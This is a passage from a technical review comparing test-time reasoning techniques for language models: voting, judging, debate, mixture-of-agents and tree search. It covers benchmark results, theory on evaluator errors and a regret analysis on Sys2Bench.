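| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% | 5.3 (0.7 to 10.7) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% | 17.3 (11.3 to 24.0) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% | 2.0 (−0.7 to 5.3) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.7) |

The first column of scores comes from a separate pool of chains, so small differences from it mean little. Even so, the two smaller models chose solutions about as well as random picking would have. The 1.5B model chose the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time.

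With the 7B model, the gap between judging and counting is no longer distinguishable from zero, mostly because the larger model's choice usually matched the most common answer. On MATH-500, the two differed on 55 questions at 1.5B, 48 at 3B and 24 at 7B. Where they differed and exactly one was right, the model's choice was right 10%, 4% and 33% of the time, respectively. That share would have to exceed 50% for judging to beat counting. The 33% is based on only six questions.

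However, the prompt restricted the model's reply to the number of the best solution, so the model had no room to check any working before it chose. A judge that could write out its comparison, or one trained to judge, might do better. Mirzaei cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which a model of about 7 billion parameters, trained to verify its own answers, beat voting.

### Mixture-of-agents on a broader test

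Wunderlich and colleagues judged techniques that share drafts more favourably. They tested each technique at a range of settings, using Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions sampled from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Technique | Setting | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | | 1 | 64.3% |
| Voting | 10 chains | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 copies, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0% |
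| Mixture-of-agents | 3 proposers, 2 layers | 4 | 70.1% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

The voting score is the best from any budget tested, up to about twenty times that of a single chain. The four-call version of mixture-of-agents beat it, so the last row's lead over voting can't come only from its larger number of calls. Self-refinement always scored below the single chain.

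Sampling error could account for some of these leads. The standard error of the difference between two accuracies near 70%, on 1,000 questions each, is about 2.0 points. Comparing the techniques question by question would reduce it, to about 1.2 points if they disagreed on 15% of the questions. Mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead over voting would then be a little over two standard errors, and debate's 1.3-point lead about one. Wunderlich and colleagues also picked each technique's best setting, from 34 settings in total, using these same questions, so the leads are probably inflated. But many mixture-of-agents settings did well, and the pattern broadly recurred on BIG-Bench Hard and with an 8B model. I expect some but not all of the lead to survive on new questions.

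The results here conflict with Mirzaei's only on debate, which scored 2.3 to 5.6 points below voting in Mirzaei's four settings and 1.3 points above it here. Neither difference is significant after correction. Both studies found self-refinement useless, and Mirzaei didn't test mixture-of-agents.

The type of question probably explains part of the difference. Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions tend to coincide, which makes voting less effective. Voting over ten chains raised Llama's score on MMLU-Pro by only 4.4 points, whereas voting over sixteen raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 by 13.6, so debate had a weaker baseline to beat on MMLU-Pro. Model size may matter too, since the larger models in Mirzaei's study were better at judging.

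Mixture-of-agents might also do better because it asks for synthesis instead of judgement. The aggregator writes out a full solution and can correct or combine the ones it reads, while Mirzaei's judge could only name a number. But when Wunderlich and colleagues swapped models between the roles, the final synthesis turned out to contribute little:

| | 8B proposers | 70B proposers |
|---|---|---|
| 8B aggregator | 51.2% | 69.6% |
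| 70B aggregator | 52.9% | 71.4% |

A 70B aggregator reading drafts from 8B proposers scored more than 11 points below the same 70B model answering alone. It seems to have followed the drafts even when it could have done better without them. Any benefit from synthesis must come mostly from the middle layers, where the proposers rewrite one another's answers. Comparing the aggregator's answers with a vote over the last proposers' answers would show whether the final aggregation call is needed.

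### Why debate may leave the odds unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. They model each copy's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. If the right answer has weight α out of a total of A, the copy gives that answer with probability p = α/A. After reading n answers, of which c are right, it adds one unit of weight for each, so its new probability is

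p′ = (α + c)/(A + n).

Suppose the copies it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Then the expected value of c is np, and the expected value of p′ is

(Ap + np)/(A + n) = p.

Some debates move a copy towards the right answer and others away from it, but on average its chance of being right stays the same. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

Debate can make the final vote less accurate even when each copy's accuracy stays the same. Suppose five copies each put a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a single wrong one. Each copy is right 60% of the time, and a vote over their independent answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round in which every copy reads all five answers, each is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is right only 67.5% of the time. The copies have now seen the same evidence, so they tend to be wrong together.

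Choi and colleagues compared voting and debate among five copies of the same model on seven tests. A vote over the initial answers scored higher on average than two rounds of the usual form of debate, which generated three times as many answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% with voting and 73.8% with debate, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 72.4% with voting and 69.3% with debate.

For Qwen, debate's loss to voting came entirely from mathematics. On simple arithmetic, voting scored 99% and debate 76%, and on GSM8K, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Averaged over the other five tests, debate was 1.3 points ahead with Qwen but 1.4 points behind with Llama, so the results don't consistently support the idea that debate suits multiple-choice questions better.

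The theorem assumes that the copies treat every answer alike, whatever reasoning comes with it. Debate can do better if right answers carry more influence than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that they do if the copies report confidence scores that rise with correctness. More varied initial answers can improve the starting odds but don't make the debate itself drift towards the right answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar drift by training models so that their private criticism of what they read favours the right answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes another group's theorem, which models debate as inference about underlying concepts and gives conditions under which it beats voting. The theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about what a model learns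 from reading.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *When Debate Helps*, using questions on which the copies had proposed both right and wrong answers. A model then read either correct reasoning or wrong reasoning of the same length, with every stated answer removed. In all four combinations of model and test, the model's odds on the right answer were at least seven times as high after correct reasoning as after wrong reasoning. These models responded to the content of the reasoning as well as to the number of copies that agreed.

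### Debate on other models

Zhao and colleagues also found that plain debate beat a vote over twenty chains, averaging 74.8% to 71.6% across eight question sets with Qwen3-4B and 60.1% to 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. Most of Qwen3-4B's gain comes from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that set, debate's lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Qwen2.5-3B, one of Mirzaei's models, gained nothing from interaction, so the studies may disagree partly because they used different models.

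The broadest replication found debate and voting about equally accurate overall. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran 23 open models, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on four tests of 100 questions each. Three copies of a model debating for three rounds averaged 84.4% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for a vote over nine chains and 80.4% for a single chain. Voting was significantly better, by 2.3 points, on commonsense questions, and the other three tests showed no clear difference. Debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting, because the copies reread earlier answers.

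Almost all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange of answers. Across the debates, copies switched from wrong to right about twice as often as from right to wrong, so individual copies improved, which differs slightly from the neutral process in the theorem. But a copy that moves to the majority answer will usually improve too, and a vote would already capture that gain. This may be why the copies got better while the final result didn't beat voting.

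Ferreira and colleagues also tried to make the copies more varied. Giving them different personas lowered accuracy, and teams of different models scored about a point lower in debate than in a vote over samples from those same models.

Debate's losses can be as large as its gains. Zhao and colleagues write its advantage over voting as

gain = H·R + M·I − V·L.

H is the share of questions on which at least one copy has the right answer but the vote is wrong, M is the share on which no copy has the right answer, and V is the share on which the vote is right. R is the rate at which debate reaches the right answer on the H questions, and I is the same rate on the M questions. L is the rate at which debate turns a right vote into a wrong answer.

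Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, show that debate can spoil about as many answers as it corrects. On 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, debate with Llama 3.1 8B corrected 47 answers that voting had got wrong and spoiled 37 that voting had got right. Debate scored 43.7% and voting 40.3%, a difference that could easily be luck. With Ministral 8B, debate corrected 27 answers and spoiled 33.

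On GSM8K, debate with Llama scored 60.7%, compared with 83.3% for voting. Each technique could generate up to 960 tokens. Voting divided them among three chains of up to 320, but the debaters had only 192 each for their first answers and less for their replies. They probably often ran out of tokens before finishing the calculation.

Long transcripts can also distort results by accident. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, some debates filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once, and the copies returned empty answers. Debate appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points, but the gap fell to 0.06 after they reran the affected cases with a larger window. Mirzaei's prompts containing eight solutions also overflowed. The failures were on the longest and hardest questions, and the remaining ones were about twenty points easier, so Mirzaei reran the missing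 cases before comparing the techniques.

### When reading leaves less room to think

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, turn the shortage of room into a theorem. Each copy has a window of W tokens for everything it reads and writes. The question takes q tokens, fixed instructions take c, and each of the other n − 1 copies contributes a message of m tokens. The room left for reasoning is

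g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m.

A chain in a vote reads no messages, so its room for reasoning stays at W − q − c. If accuracy never falls with more room, and reading messages doesn't raise the accuracy a debater could reach with unlimited room, then each voting chain is at least as accurate as each debater. A vote over n chains is therefore at least as accurate as a vote over n debaters, assuming their errors are equally correlated. This result covers the debaters' answers before revision, so it leaves out any gain from revising them.

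Adding one debater can sharply reduce accuracy, because the messages each debater has to read take up tokens it needs for reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a curve to Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K at different reasoning lengths. With a 1,600-token window and their typical message length of 320 tokens, four debaters have 448 tokens each for reasoning, and each has a predicted accuracy of about 86%. A fifth debater leaves each with 128 tokens, too few for most solutions, and the predicted accuracy falls below 1%.

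They then compared voting with actual debates, including one round of revision, in 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them and was significantly better in 57%. Debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The average gap was 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens but less than one point at around 6,000.

With a large context window, the theorem gives voting only a small advantage, and which method does better depends on whether reading other solutions helps a model reason. Nguyen and colleagues measured this for four combinations of model and task and found that it helped slightly in some and hurt slightly in others. Wunderlich and colleagues gave each copy of the model its own context, so their results for debate and mixture-of-agents don't conflict with the theorem.

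## Searching over partial solutions

In debate and mixture-of-agents, the model finishes each solution before reconsidering it. Tree search scores partial solutions, so its results depend heavily on how good those early scores are.

### Tree of Thoughts

Yao and colleagues call each step of a solution a "thought". A thought has to be small enough for the model to produce several good alternatives, and large enough for it to judge whether each one helps. In their experiments, a thought was an equation in Game of 24, a word in a crossword and a short plan in a writing task.

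The model can write each candidate independently, which works well when there are many possibilities, as with paragraphs. If there are only a few, asking for a list in one response works better, because independent samples would often repeat one another. To score the candidates, the model either rates each partial solution separately or compares them all and votes for the most promising one.

On Game of 24, the search was breadth-first, a form of beam search:

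1. The program starts with a set that contains only the problem.
2. For each partial solution in the set, the model proposes up to k next steps.
3. The model scores every extended solution.
4. The program keeps the b solutions with the highest scores and permanently discards the rest.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the model writes its answer from the best solution left.

A round can require b × k evaluations. With five partial solutions (b = 5), eight proposals for each (k = 8) and three ratings per proposal, choosing the next equation takes 120 ratings.

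Depth-first search follows the most promising candidate until it reaches an answer or the score drops below a threshold. It then goes back one step and tries the next candidate. Yao and colleagues used this search on 20 small crosswords, with GPT-4 checking after each word whether every remaining clue could still be filled. The search completed four puzzles and got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for single chains. A version that couldn't backtrack got 20% of the words right, though it was also limited to 20 steps instead of 100.

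As the evaluator for the crosswords, GPT-4 judged a correct grid impossible because it mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling. When Yao and colleagues turned pruning off, the search reached the solutions of four puzzles, including three it had failed to solve with pruning. But it returned only one of the four, and its share of correct words fell to 41.5%. Imperfect pruning was better than none, because without pruning the search used too many of its 100 steps on bad grids.

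### RAP

RAP describes a problem as a series of states and actions. In Blocksworld, a state is an arrangement of the blocks and an action is a move. In a word problem, a state holds the quantities worked out so far and an action is the next sub-question. The model serves as its own simulator by predicting the state each action leads to.

Hao and colleagues combine this with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four phases:

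1. **Selection.** Starting from the initial state, the program moves down the existing tree. At each state s it takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(c)),

where Q(s,a) is the estimated future reward of the action, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(c) is the number of visits to the state that the action leads to, and w sets how much the search explores.

2. **Expansion.** At the end of that path, the model proposes several actions and predicts the state after each.
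3. **Simulation.** The model continues from a new state until it reaches an end, taking the action with the highest immediate reward each time.
4. **Back-up.** The program uses the rewards along the path to update Q for every action on it.

Suppose the search has visited a state seven times, taking action A six times with an estimated value of 0.8 and action B once with a value of 0.5. With w = 1, A scores 0.8 + 0.57 = 1.37 and B scores 0.5 + 1.39 = 1.89, so the search tries B. If B's value stays at 0.5, the search tries B twice in a row before returning to A. A low early score therefore only delays a branch, whereas beam search would remove it. The search can still miss an action that the model never proposed.

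The reward can combine several signals, including the probability the model assigns to the action and the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct. For a sub-question, the program can also sample several answers and measure how often they agree.

In Blocksworld, RAP also had help from outside the model. The domain's rules supplied the list of legal moves, and the reward counted how many goal conditions the predicted arrangement met. With LLaMA-33B and ten iterations, RAP solved all of the two-step problems, 86% of the four-step ones and 26% of the six-step ones. Ten sampled chains with a perfect judge would have solved 23%, 7% and none, but the chains had to avoid illegal moves unaided. A fairer comparison would have let them choose from the same list of moves. If Parashar and colleagues kept this design in Sys2Bench, the rules may also explain part of RAP's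 success there.

RAP's advantage was much smaller on GSM8K, where it scored 48.6% with ten iterations, compared with 46.8% for a vote over ten chains. An iteration also takes far more computation than a chain, because the model proposes several sub-questions and answers them repeatedly. On ProntoQA, RAP produced a valid proof 78.8% of the time, while a single chain did so 64.8% of the time. Tree of Thoughts did badly on the same task in Sys2Bench. One difference is that each of RAP's actions was a choice among the rules given in the problem, which makes the model less likely to invent a rule.

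### What the task has to provide

Tree search needs a problem that divides into steps, a useful way to score unfinished solutions, and few enough options that it can try a reasonable fraction of them.

| Task | A natural step | What an early score can use | Options at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | An equation | Whether the remaining numbers can still make 24 | At most 36, then 18, then 6 |
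| Blocksworld | A move | Whether the move is legal, and how much of the goal it achieves | A handful |
| ProntoQA | Applying a rule | Whether the rule applies | The rules in the problem |
| GSM8K | A sub-question and its answer | The model's opinion, and agreement between repeated answers | Open-ended |
| StrategyQA | A supporting fact | The model's opinion | Open-ended |

Even a score that a program can calculate may mislead the search. In one of Hao and colleagues' Blocksworld examples, the model first puts the orange block on the red one. This meets one condition of the goal but makes another impossible to meet without undoing the move, so a score that counts the conditions met rewards a mistake. RAP also made this mistake in its early iterations, then found the right plan on another branch.

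In Blocksworld, a solver can always recover from a bad move, because a later move can undo it. In Game of 24, combining the wrong two numbers can make the puzzle unsolvable. An early error is therefore more serious there, but also easier to detect, because an evaluator can try the few ways to combine the remaining numbers.

For commonsense questions, the model's judgments may be almost useless as scores. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge its final answers to CommonSenseQA, it accepted 98.7% of the correct answers but rejected only 6% of the wrong ones. On competition mathematics, it rejected 46% of the wrong answers. GPT-4 was judging complete answers in these tests, but there is no obvious reason why partial ones would be easier to judge.

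Writing has no fixed steps, but search helped somewhat. When GPT-4 chose among five plans and then among five passages, its texts scored 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 6.93 for a single plan and passage. Ordinary drafts revised up to five times scored 7.67, so tree search had no clear advantage over revision.

The number of options limits how deep a search can go. Hao and colleagues estimate that a six-step Blocksworld problem can have 5⁶, or 15,625, possible action sequences, and a twelve-step problem 244 million. With Llama 2 70B and ten iterations, RAP solved 74% of the six-step problems, 48% of the eight-step ones and 9% of the twelve-step ones.

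### How pruning errors add up

When a search follows one path to the end, the ideal score for a partial solution is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from it. Hariri and colleagues point out that the ranking often matters more than the exact values. An evaluator that gives every candidate twice its true chance of success will still prune correctly.

Suppose exactly one partial solution at each step can lead to a correct answer, and it survives each round of pruning with probability q. The chance that it survives d rounds is then q^d. With q = 0.9, it is 66% after 4 rounds and 12% after 20, the maximum depths that Sys2Bench used for Game of 24 and Trip Plan, respectively. A 50% chance of surviving 20 rounds requires a q of about 0.966.

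Unlike this example, most problems have more than one correct path. If three separate paths were correct and each had a 12% chance of surviving, at least one would survive 32% of the time, assuming they survived independently. The gain is larger if there are alternatives at every step. If each round has two correct candidates and each survives 90% of the time, the search loses both in only 1% of rounds, so it has an 82% chance of still having a correct path after 20 rounds.

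Keeping more candidates also raises q, but by less than one might expect, because each extra partial solution adds candidates that could outscore the right one in the next round. In the next example, the model proposes ten steps for each partial solution the search kept, and only one of the resulting candidates is right. Each wrong candidate has a fixed, independent chance of outscoring the right one.

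| Chance that a wrong candidate outscores the right one | Right one survives if the search keeps 1 | Right one survives if the search keeps 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 45% |
| 5% | 63% | 90% |
| 1% | 91% | Over 99.9% |

A beam five times as wide takes about five times as much compute. It adds 27 points with the middle evaluator but 6 with the worst, because extra width can't make up for an evaluator that often scores wrong steps above correct ones.

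Backtracking helps when a mistake only becomes visible later. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tested it on texts where a trained model was about to make an error. Continuing normally gave a correct completion 33% of the time. Deleting the last token before continuing raised this to 37%, and deleting the last eight raised it to 79%. The cause of an error often lay several tokens before the error, so rejecting only the latest token would have left the cause in place.

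Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical example of the same benefit in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. Their evaluator scores each step correctly but one step late. Its scores don't help choose the current step, but a procedure that can go back can use them to judge the previous one. Their algorithm, VGB, moves randomly through the tree, either adding a step or removing the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores. They prove that, for a broad class of evaluator errors, its results don't get worse as the text gets longer.

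They also prove that small scoring errors can accumulate without backtracking. If each score can be wrong by a factor of up to 1 + ε, the distribution of outputs after H steps can differ from the intended one by an amount that grows like ε√H. This result concerns how often each output appears, not whether it is correct. In their example, the outputs should be strings without the letter c, and the flawed evaluator produces valid strings with too many a's. The result matters most to someone who wants varied solutions.

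### Evaluator and proposer on Game of 24

Yao et al. and Wang et al. both varied which model did each job in Tree of Thoughts to find out which job needs the stronger model. They used the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores and prices are of historical interest.

| Model that proposes | Model that evaluates | Solved, Yao and colleagues | Solved, Wang and colleagues | Cost of 100 puzzles, Wang and colleagues |
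|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | $159.87 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 72% | $33.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% | 38% | |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% | | |

The proposer mattered more than the evaluator. In Wang and colleagues' test, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as proposer lowered the score by 38 points. Replacing the evaluator instead lowered it by 4 points, which could easily be due to chance with only 100 puzzles, and cut the price by almost 80%. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) likewise concludes that larger models are better at generating steps but not at telling good ones from bad.

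The evaluator still matters. Besides the steep fall with random choices, Wang and colleagues found a significant drop when GPT-4 rated each candidate once instead of three times. GPT-3.5 was evidently good enough for a game with three steps and at most three numbers left to judge. Over 20 steps, a small difference between evaluators would compound, so the cheap combination may not work as well on long problems.

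These experiments also allow a rough comparison with best-of-N. Yao and colleagues report about 5,500 generated tokens per puzzle for tree search and 6,700 for a hundred chains. Even with a perfect checker, the chains scored 25 points lower. However, the paper puts the cost of tree search at 74 cents per puzzle, while the tokens it reports would cost only 37 cents at OpenAI's prices at the time, which do reproduce its figure for the chains. If the true token count for tree search is twice the reported one, a fair comparison would use more chains. Even doubling their number would probably not add 25 points, because coverage usually rises slowly by the hundredth sample.

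### How good an evaluator has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the evaluator directly by simulating evaluators of different quality. Each simulated evaluator returned a program's true score, s, with probability τ and the opposite, 1 − s, otherwise. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries for two datasets, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K.

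Tree search did worse than best-of-N on all three datasets when τ was 0.8 or lower. At 0.9, its accuracy rose sharply and it began to outperform best-of-N. Even with a perfect evaluator, its lead was modest (76.2% to 71.0% on Spider and 29.3% to 27.0% on Bird), and only the Spider result was statistically significant.

The 90% threshold probably depends on how this search scored a step. The model completed the program several times from that step, and the search gave the step the highest score among those completions. If five completions are all wrong, the chance that the evaluator gives at least one of them a top score is 67% with τ = 0.8 and 41% with τ = 0.9. A search that averaged the scores might tolerate a weaker evaluator.

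Chen and colleagues then used real models as evaluators. GPT-3.5 chose a correct program over a wrong one 67.0% of the time on Spider, 64.3% on Bird and 72.1% on GSM8K. Running the programs, rejecting those that crashed and showing GPT-3.5 the output raised these figures to 90.0%, 89.2% and 76.5%. Most of the gain on the database tasks came from checking that the program runs.

Although this improved evaluator had reached the supposed threshold, tree search with it scored 66.0% on Spider, while best-of-N scored 67.0%. Random errors may be easier to overcome than a real model's errors, since a model tends to overrate the same kind of program repeatedly. On Bird, tree search took 263 seconds per question and best-of-N took 18. GPT-4 Turbo already reached 93.8% on GSM8K without running the programs, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the full search because of its price. Their conclusion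 that models were not yet good enough evaluators is therefore weak evidence about current models.

A trained verifier doesn't remove the problem. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the coverage of beam search and independent sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models. They tested one verifier that predicted whether a partial solution would end in the right answer and another that judged whether its steps were correct. When each technique produced one solution, beam search had higher coverage, by over 20 points in some settings. With 32 solutions, its coverage was lower than that of independent sampling, by about 5 to 10 points on GSM8K and 20 to 30 on the harder MATH.

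The single-solution comparison favors the search, which generated eight candidates at each step to produce that one solution. A fairer comparison would be with best-of-eight sampling using the same verifier. The search's later loss is also more striking because it generated roughly eight times as much text. However, measuring coverage puts the search at a disadvantage, because its surviving paths share their early steps and so tend to fail together.

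Yu and colleagues examined failed searches by completing each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the answer-predicting verifier, the model had produced usable partial solutions, but the verifier had discarded them all. With 32 solutions, search with this verifier scored 3 points below sampling on the easiest level of MATH and 24 points below on the hardest. The gap is larger on hard problems because correct paths are rarer, so the verifier has fewer chances to keep one.

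### Checking complete plans

In planning tasks, an external checker can replace learned scores. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024 having the model write a complete plan and the checker test it. If the plan fails, the checker reports the fault, such as a move whose preconditions don't hold, and the model uses that report to try again. The loop ends when a plan passes or the budget runs out. A correct checker never accepts an invalid plan, and because the checker tests only complete plans, no evaluator can discard a good beginning.

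Repeatedly generating complete plans works only if the model produces a valid one often enough. If it gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, it produces a valid plan 36% of the time and needs fewer than three independent attempts on average. At 80% per step, it needs about 87. Feedback can reduce that number if the model fixes the reported error without introducing another.

A program can also check a plan before it is complete. It can safely reject an illegal move, since no continuation can make the plan valid again. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) builds this into Monte Carlo tree search. Symbolic constraints remove infeasible actions, and in some of its tasks a language model scores the rest. The quality of the scores still affects how quickly the search finds a plan. The constraints depend partly on how the model interprets the request, so they can be wrong, although the method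 tolerated moderate errors.

A classical planning program can do the whole search when the problem has a formal description. Hao and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such programs cover only narrow domains, while RAP also handles word problems and logic written in ordinary language. Since a classical planner can already solve Blocksworld problems, searching with a language model there is mainly a way to test the model.

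### Different searches for different problems

The best order of exploration depends on the problem, even within one task. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, studied Countdown, a version of Game of 24 in which the target can be any number. Both depth-first and breadth-first search would eventually solve every puzzle, but with a limited budget and rules of thumb for pruning, some puzzles were practical to solve with only one of the two.

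They trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to write out a whole search of this sort as text in each chain of thought. A model trained on both kinds of search tended to use the same one across many samples of a given puzzle. Balancing the training data didn't fix this.

Suppose depth-first search solves a puzzle in 10% of attempts and breadth-first search never does. If twenty samples are divided equally between the two methods, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If the model picks a method at random for each sample, the chance is 64%. But if it uses the same method for all twenty, and is equally likely to choose either, the chance is 44%. Dividing the samples deliberately helps almost entirely because it keeps the model from using one method for all of them.

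Wu and colleagues did this with a separate model for each kind of search. With 1,024 samples, coverage rose by up to 8% on ordinary puzzles and up to 20% on puzzles chosen because only one kind of search could solve them. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same or fell slightly. The method needs extra training and a checker that can pick out the right answer, so it isn't a purely inference-time technique.

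In *A Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Framework for Adaptive Inference-Time Reasoning*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) divide each step into a plan, such as "set up an equation for the price", and its execution. They find that planning is generally harder, but errors in execution are more likely to spread to later steps. Their method first searches for a good plan, then tries several ways to carry it out.

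Suppose a plan is right 30% of the time and its execution 60% of the time. A model that writes both together needs 5.6 attempts on average, or about 11 pieces of text. Searching for the plan and then the execution takes an average of 3.3 plans and 1.7 executions, or about 5 pieces. This assumes that the evaluator can identify a good plan, which is the hard part. The method also stops sampling early when enough candidates score highly and adds samples when none does.

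Cui and colleagues report better accuracy with less redundant computation on mathematics and programming. But an earlier version, *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025), shows how much the evaluator contributes. On the mathematics tests, a trained judge with 32 billion parameters scored the steps of models with 1.5 to 8 billion, so a fair comparison with voting has to include the judge's computation. The judge's training labels were also generous. A step counted as good if any of five continuations reached the right answer, so a flawed step that the model could recover from one time in five would be labelled good 67% of the time. For programming, the researchers dropped a language model's criticism because it added little, and used the share of test cases passed instead.

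### Search around reasoning models

A reasoning model can try an approach, detect that it has failed and backtrack within a single chain of thought. In Sys2Bench, o1 solved 73% of the Game of 24 puzzles this way, slightly more than Llama 405B did with Tree of Thoughts. There is little direct evidence on whether adding an external search to a reasoning model still helps. For most tasks, it probably isn't worth the extra computation.

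Partial chains from a reasoning model are harder to score. A wrong equation in a short solution usually means a wrong answer, but a reasoning model may check and correct the equation a few hundred tokens later. An evaluator that drops the chain at the first error would therefore discard many chains that would have succeeded. An evaluator trained on short, tidy solutions would be especially likely to do this.

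Branching also takes a lot of compute. Suppose a model normally writes 10,000 tokens, and a search divides them into ten sections, writes five versions of each and keeps the best. The search generates 50,000 tokens, as many as five complete chains, plus any the evaluator uses. Generation must also pause for evaluation after every section, while the five chains could run in parallel.

The case for an outer search is stronger when the search brings in information the model doesn't have. For instance, an exact simulator can correct errors that a longer chain of thought might repeat. A useful comparison would give the reasoning model the same simulator as a tool and let it decide when to backtrack.

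Tree search may be more useful in training than in answering. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes methods that branch a model's attempts where it is least certain, instead of sampling every attempt from the beginning. One of them, TreePO, reuses the key-value cache across branches and reduces the computation needed to generate the attempts by up to 43%. Another, TreeRL, uses the tree to assign credit to individual steps, so it needs no separately trained judge. The search happens during training, so the finished model can answer with a single chain.

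## What it means for no technique to dominate

With Llama 405B, tree search beat voting by 63 points on Game of 24 and lost to it by 32 points on Blocksworld, so neither technique dominates the other for that model. Knowing this is of little help in choosing between them, because one technique could still be better on almost every task.

### How little the claim requires

In symbols, with a(A, t, b) as the accuracy of technique A on task t at budget b, A dominates B if

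a(A, t, b) ≥ a(B, t, b) for every t and b,

with a strict inequality at least once. To show that A doesn't dominate B, it is enough to find one task and one budget at which B is more accurate. A single reversal, meaning one setting where A leads and another where B leads, therefore rules out dominance in both directions. Suppose voting beat tree search by 20 points on 99 tasks and lost by one point on the hundredth. It would still be true that neither dominates.

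The claim that no technique dominates also gets easier to establish as a study grows. Each added task, model or budget is another chance for technique B to beat technique A, and once B has done so in one case, adding more cases cannot make A dominant.

A reversal counts only if it is real, and chance produces many false ones. Suppose A is truly better than B on eleven tasks, each time by one standard error of the measured difference. The chance that A comes out ahead on all eleven is 0.84¹¹, or 15%, so 85% of such studies would report at least one false reversal. Even if A's true lead were two standard errors on every task, 22% of studies would still report one.

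The reversal between voting and tree search is far too large for that, but the one between voting and the single chain is not. The single chain led by one point on Game of 24 and by two or three on ProntoQA, and voting did as well or better on the other tasks. So Sys2Bench doesn't rule out that voting is at least as accurate as a single chain on every task when there is enough compute for five chains.

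### Three stronger claims

People who say that no technique dominates often seem to mean something stronger.

For any fixed set of task weights, some technique must have the best average or tie for it, so the claim that no technique has the best average is false. The leader can still change between weightings that people might reasonably use. That takes more than one reversal, because a small loss on one task rarely changes which technique leads on average.

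Another claim is that no technique makes a good default. Whether that is true depends on how much accuracy a user is prepared to lose. In the invented example with a hundred tasks, voting would be an excellent default because it never loses more than one point. To show that no good default exists, a study has to find that every technique loses substantial accuracy on tasks that matter to the user.

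One can also claim that no technique is on the Pareto front at every budget. A technique leaves the front when an alternative uses less of the budget and is at least as accurate. On MMLU-Pro, for example, mixture-of-agents with four calls beat a vote over ten chains, so the vote is off the front if the budget is measured in calls. A technique can stay on the front at every budget without dominating any other technique on individual tasks, because the front is usually drawn from averages. Being on the front is also weak praise, since the technique that uses the least budget is always on it, however inaccurate it is.

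### Regret on Sys2Bench

Regret measures how much a fixed choice loses. For technique A on task t, it is

r(A, t) = max_B a(B, t) − a(A, t),

the gap between A and the best technique for that task. The technique with the lowest average regret is also the one with the highest average accuracy, because the maximum is the same for every technique. Regret is still useful because it shows how far the choice is from ideal and where the losses occur.

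The table applies this to the scores that Parashar and colleagues report for Llama 405B, in percentage points. The single-chain scores on GSM8K and Blocksworld and the voting score on HotPotQA are estimates. Each is based on the assumption that Llama 405B's gap between a single chain and voting was the average of the gaps for Llama 70B and GPT-4o mini. The sign ≈ marks regrets calculated from an estimated or rounded score.

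| Task | Single chain | Voting | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | ≈1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| AQuA | 8.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| ProntoQA | 0 | ≈2.5 | ≈29 |
| HotPotQA | ≈4 | 0 | ≈13.5 |
| StrategyQA | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Game of 24 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Bin packing | 36.0 | 17.0 | 0 |
| Blocksworld | ≈4 | 0 | 32.2 |
| Trip Plan | 7.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Calendar Plan | 0.8 | 0 | 5.6 |
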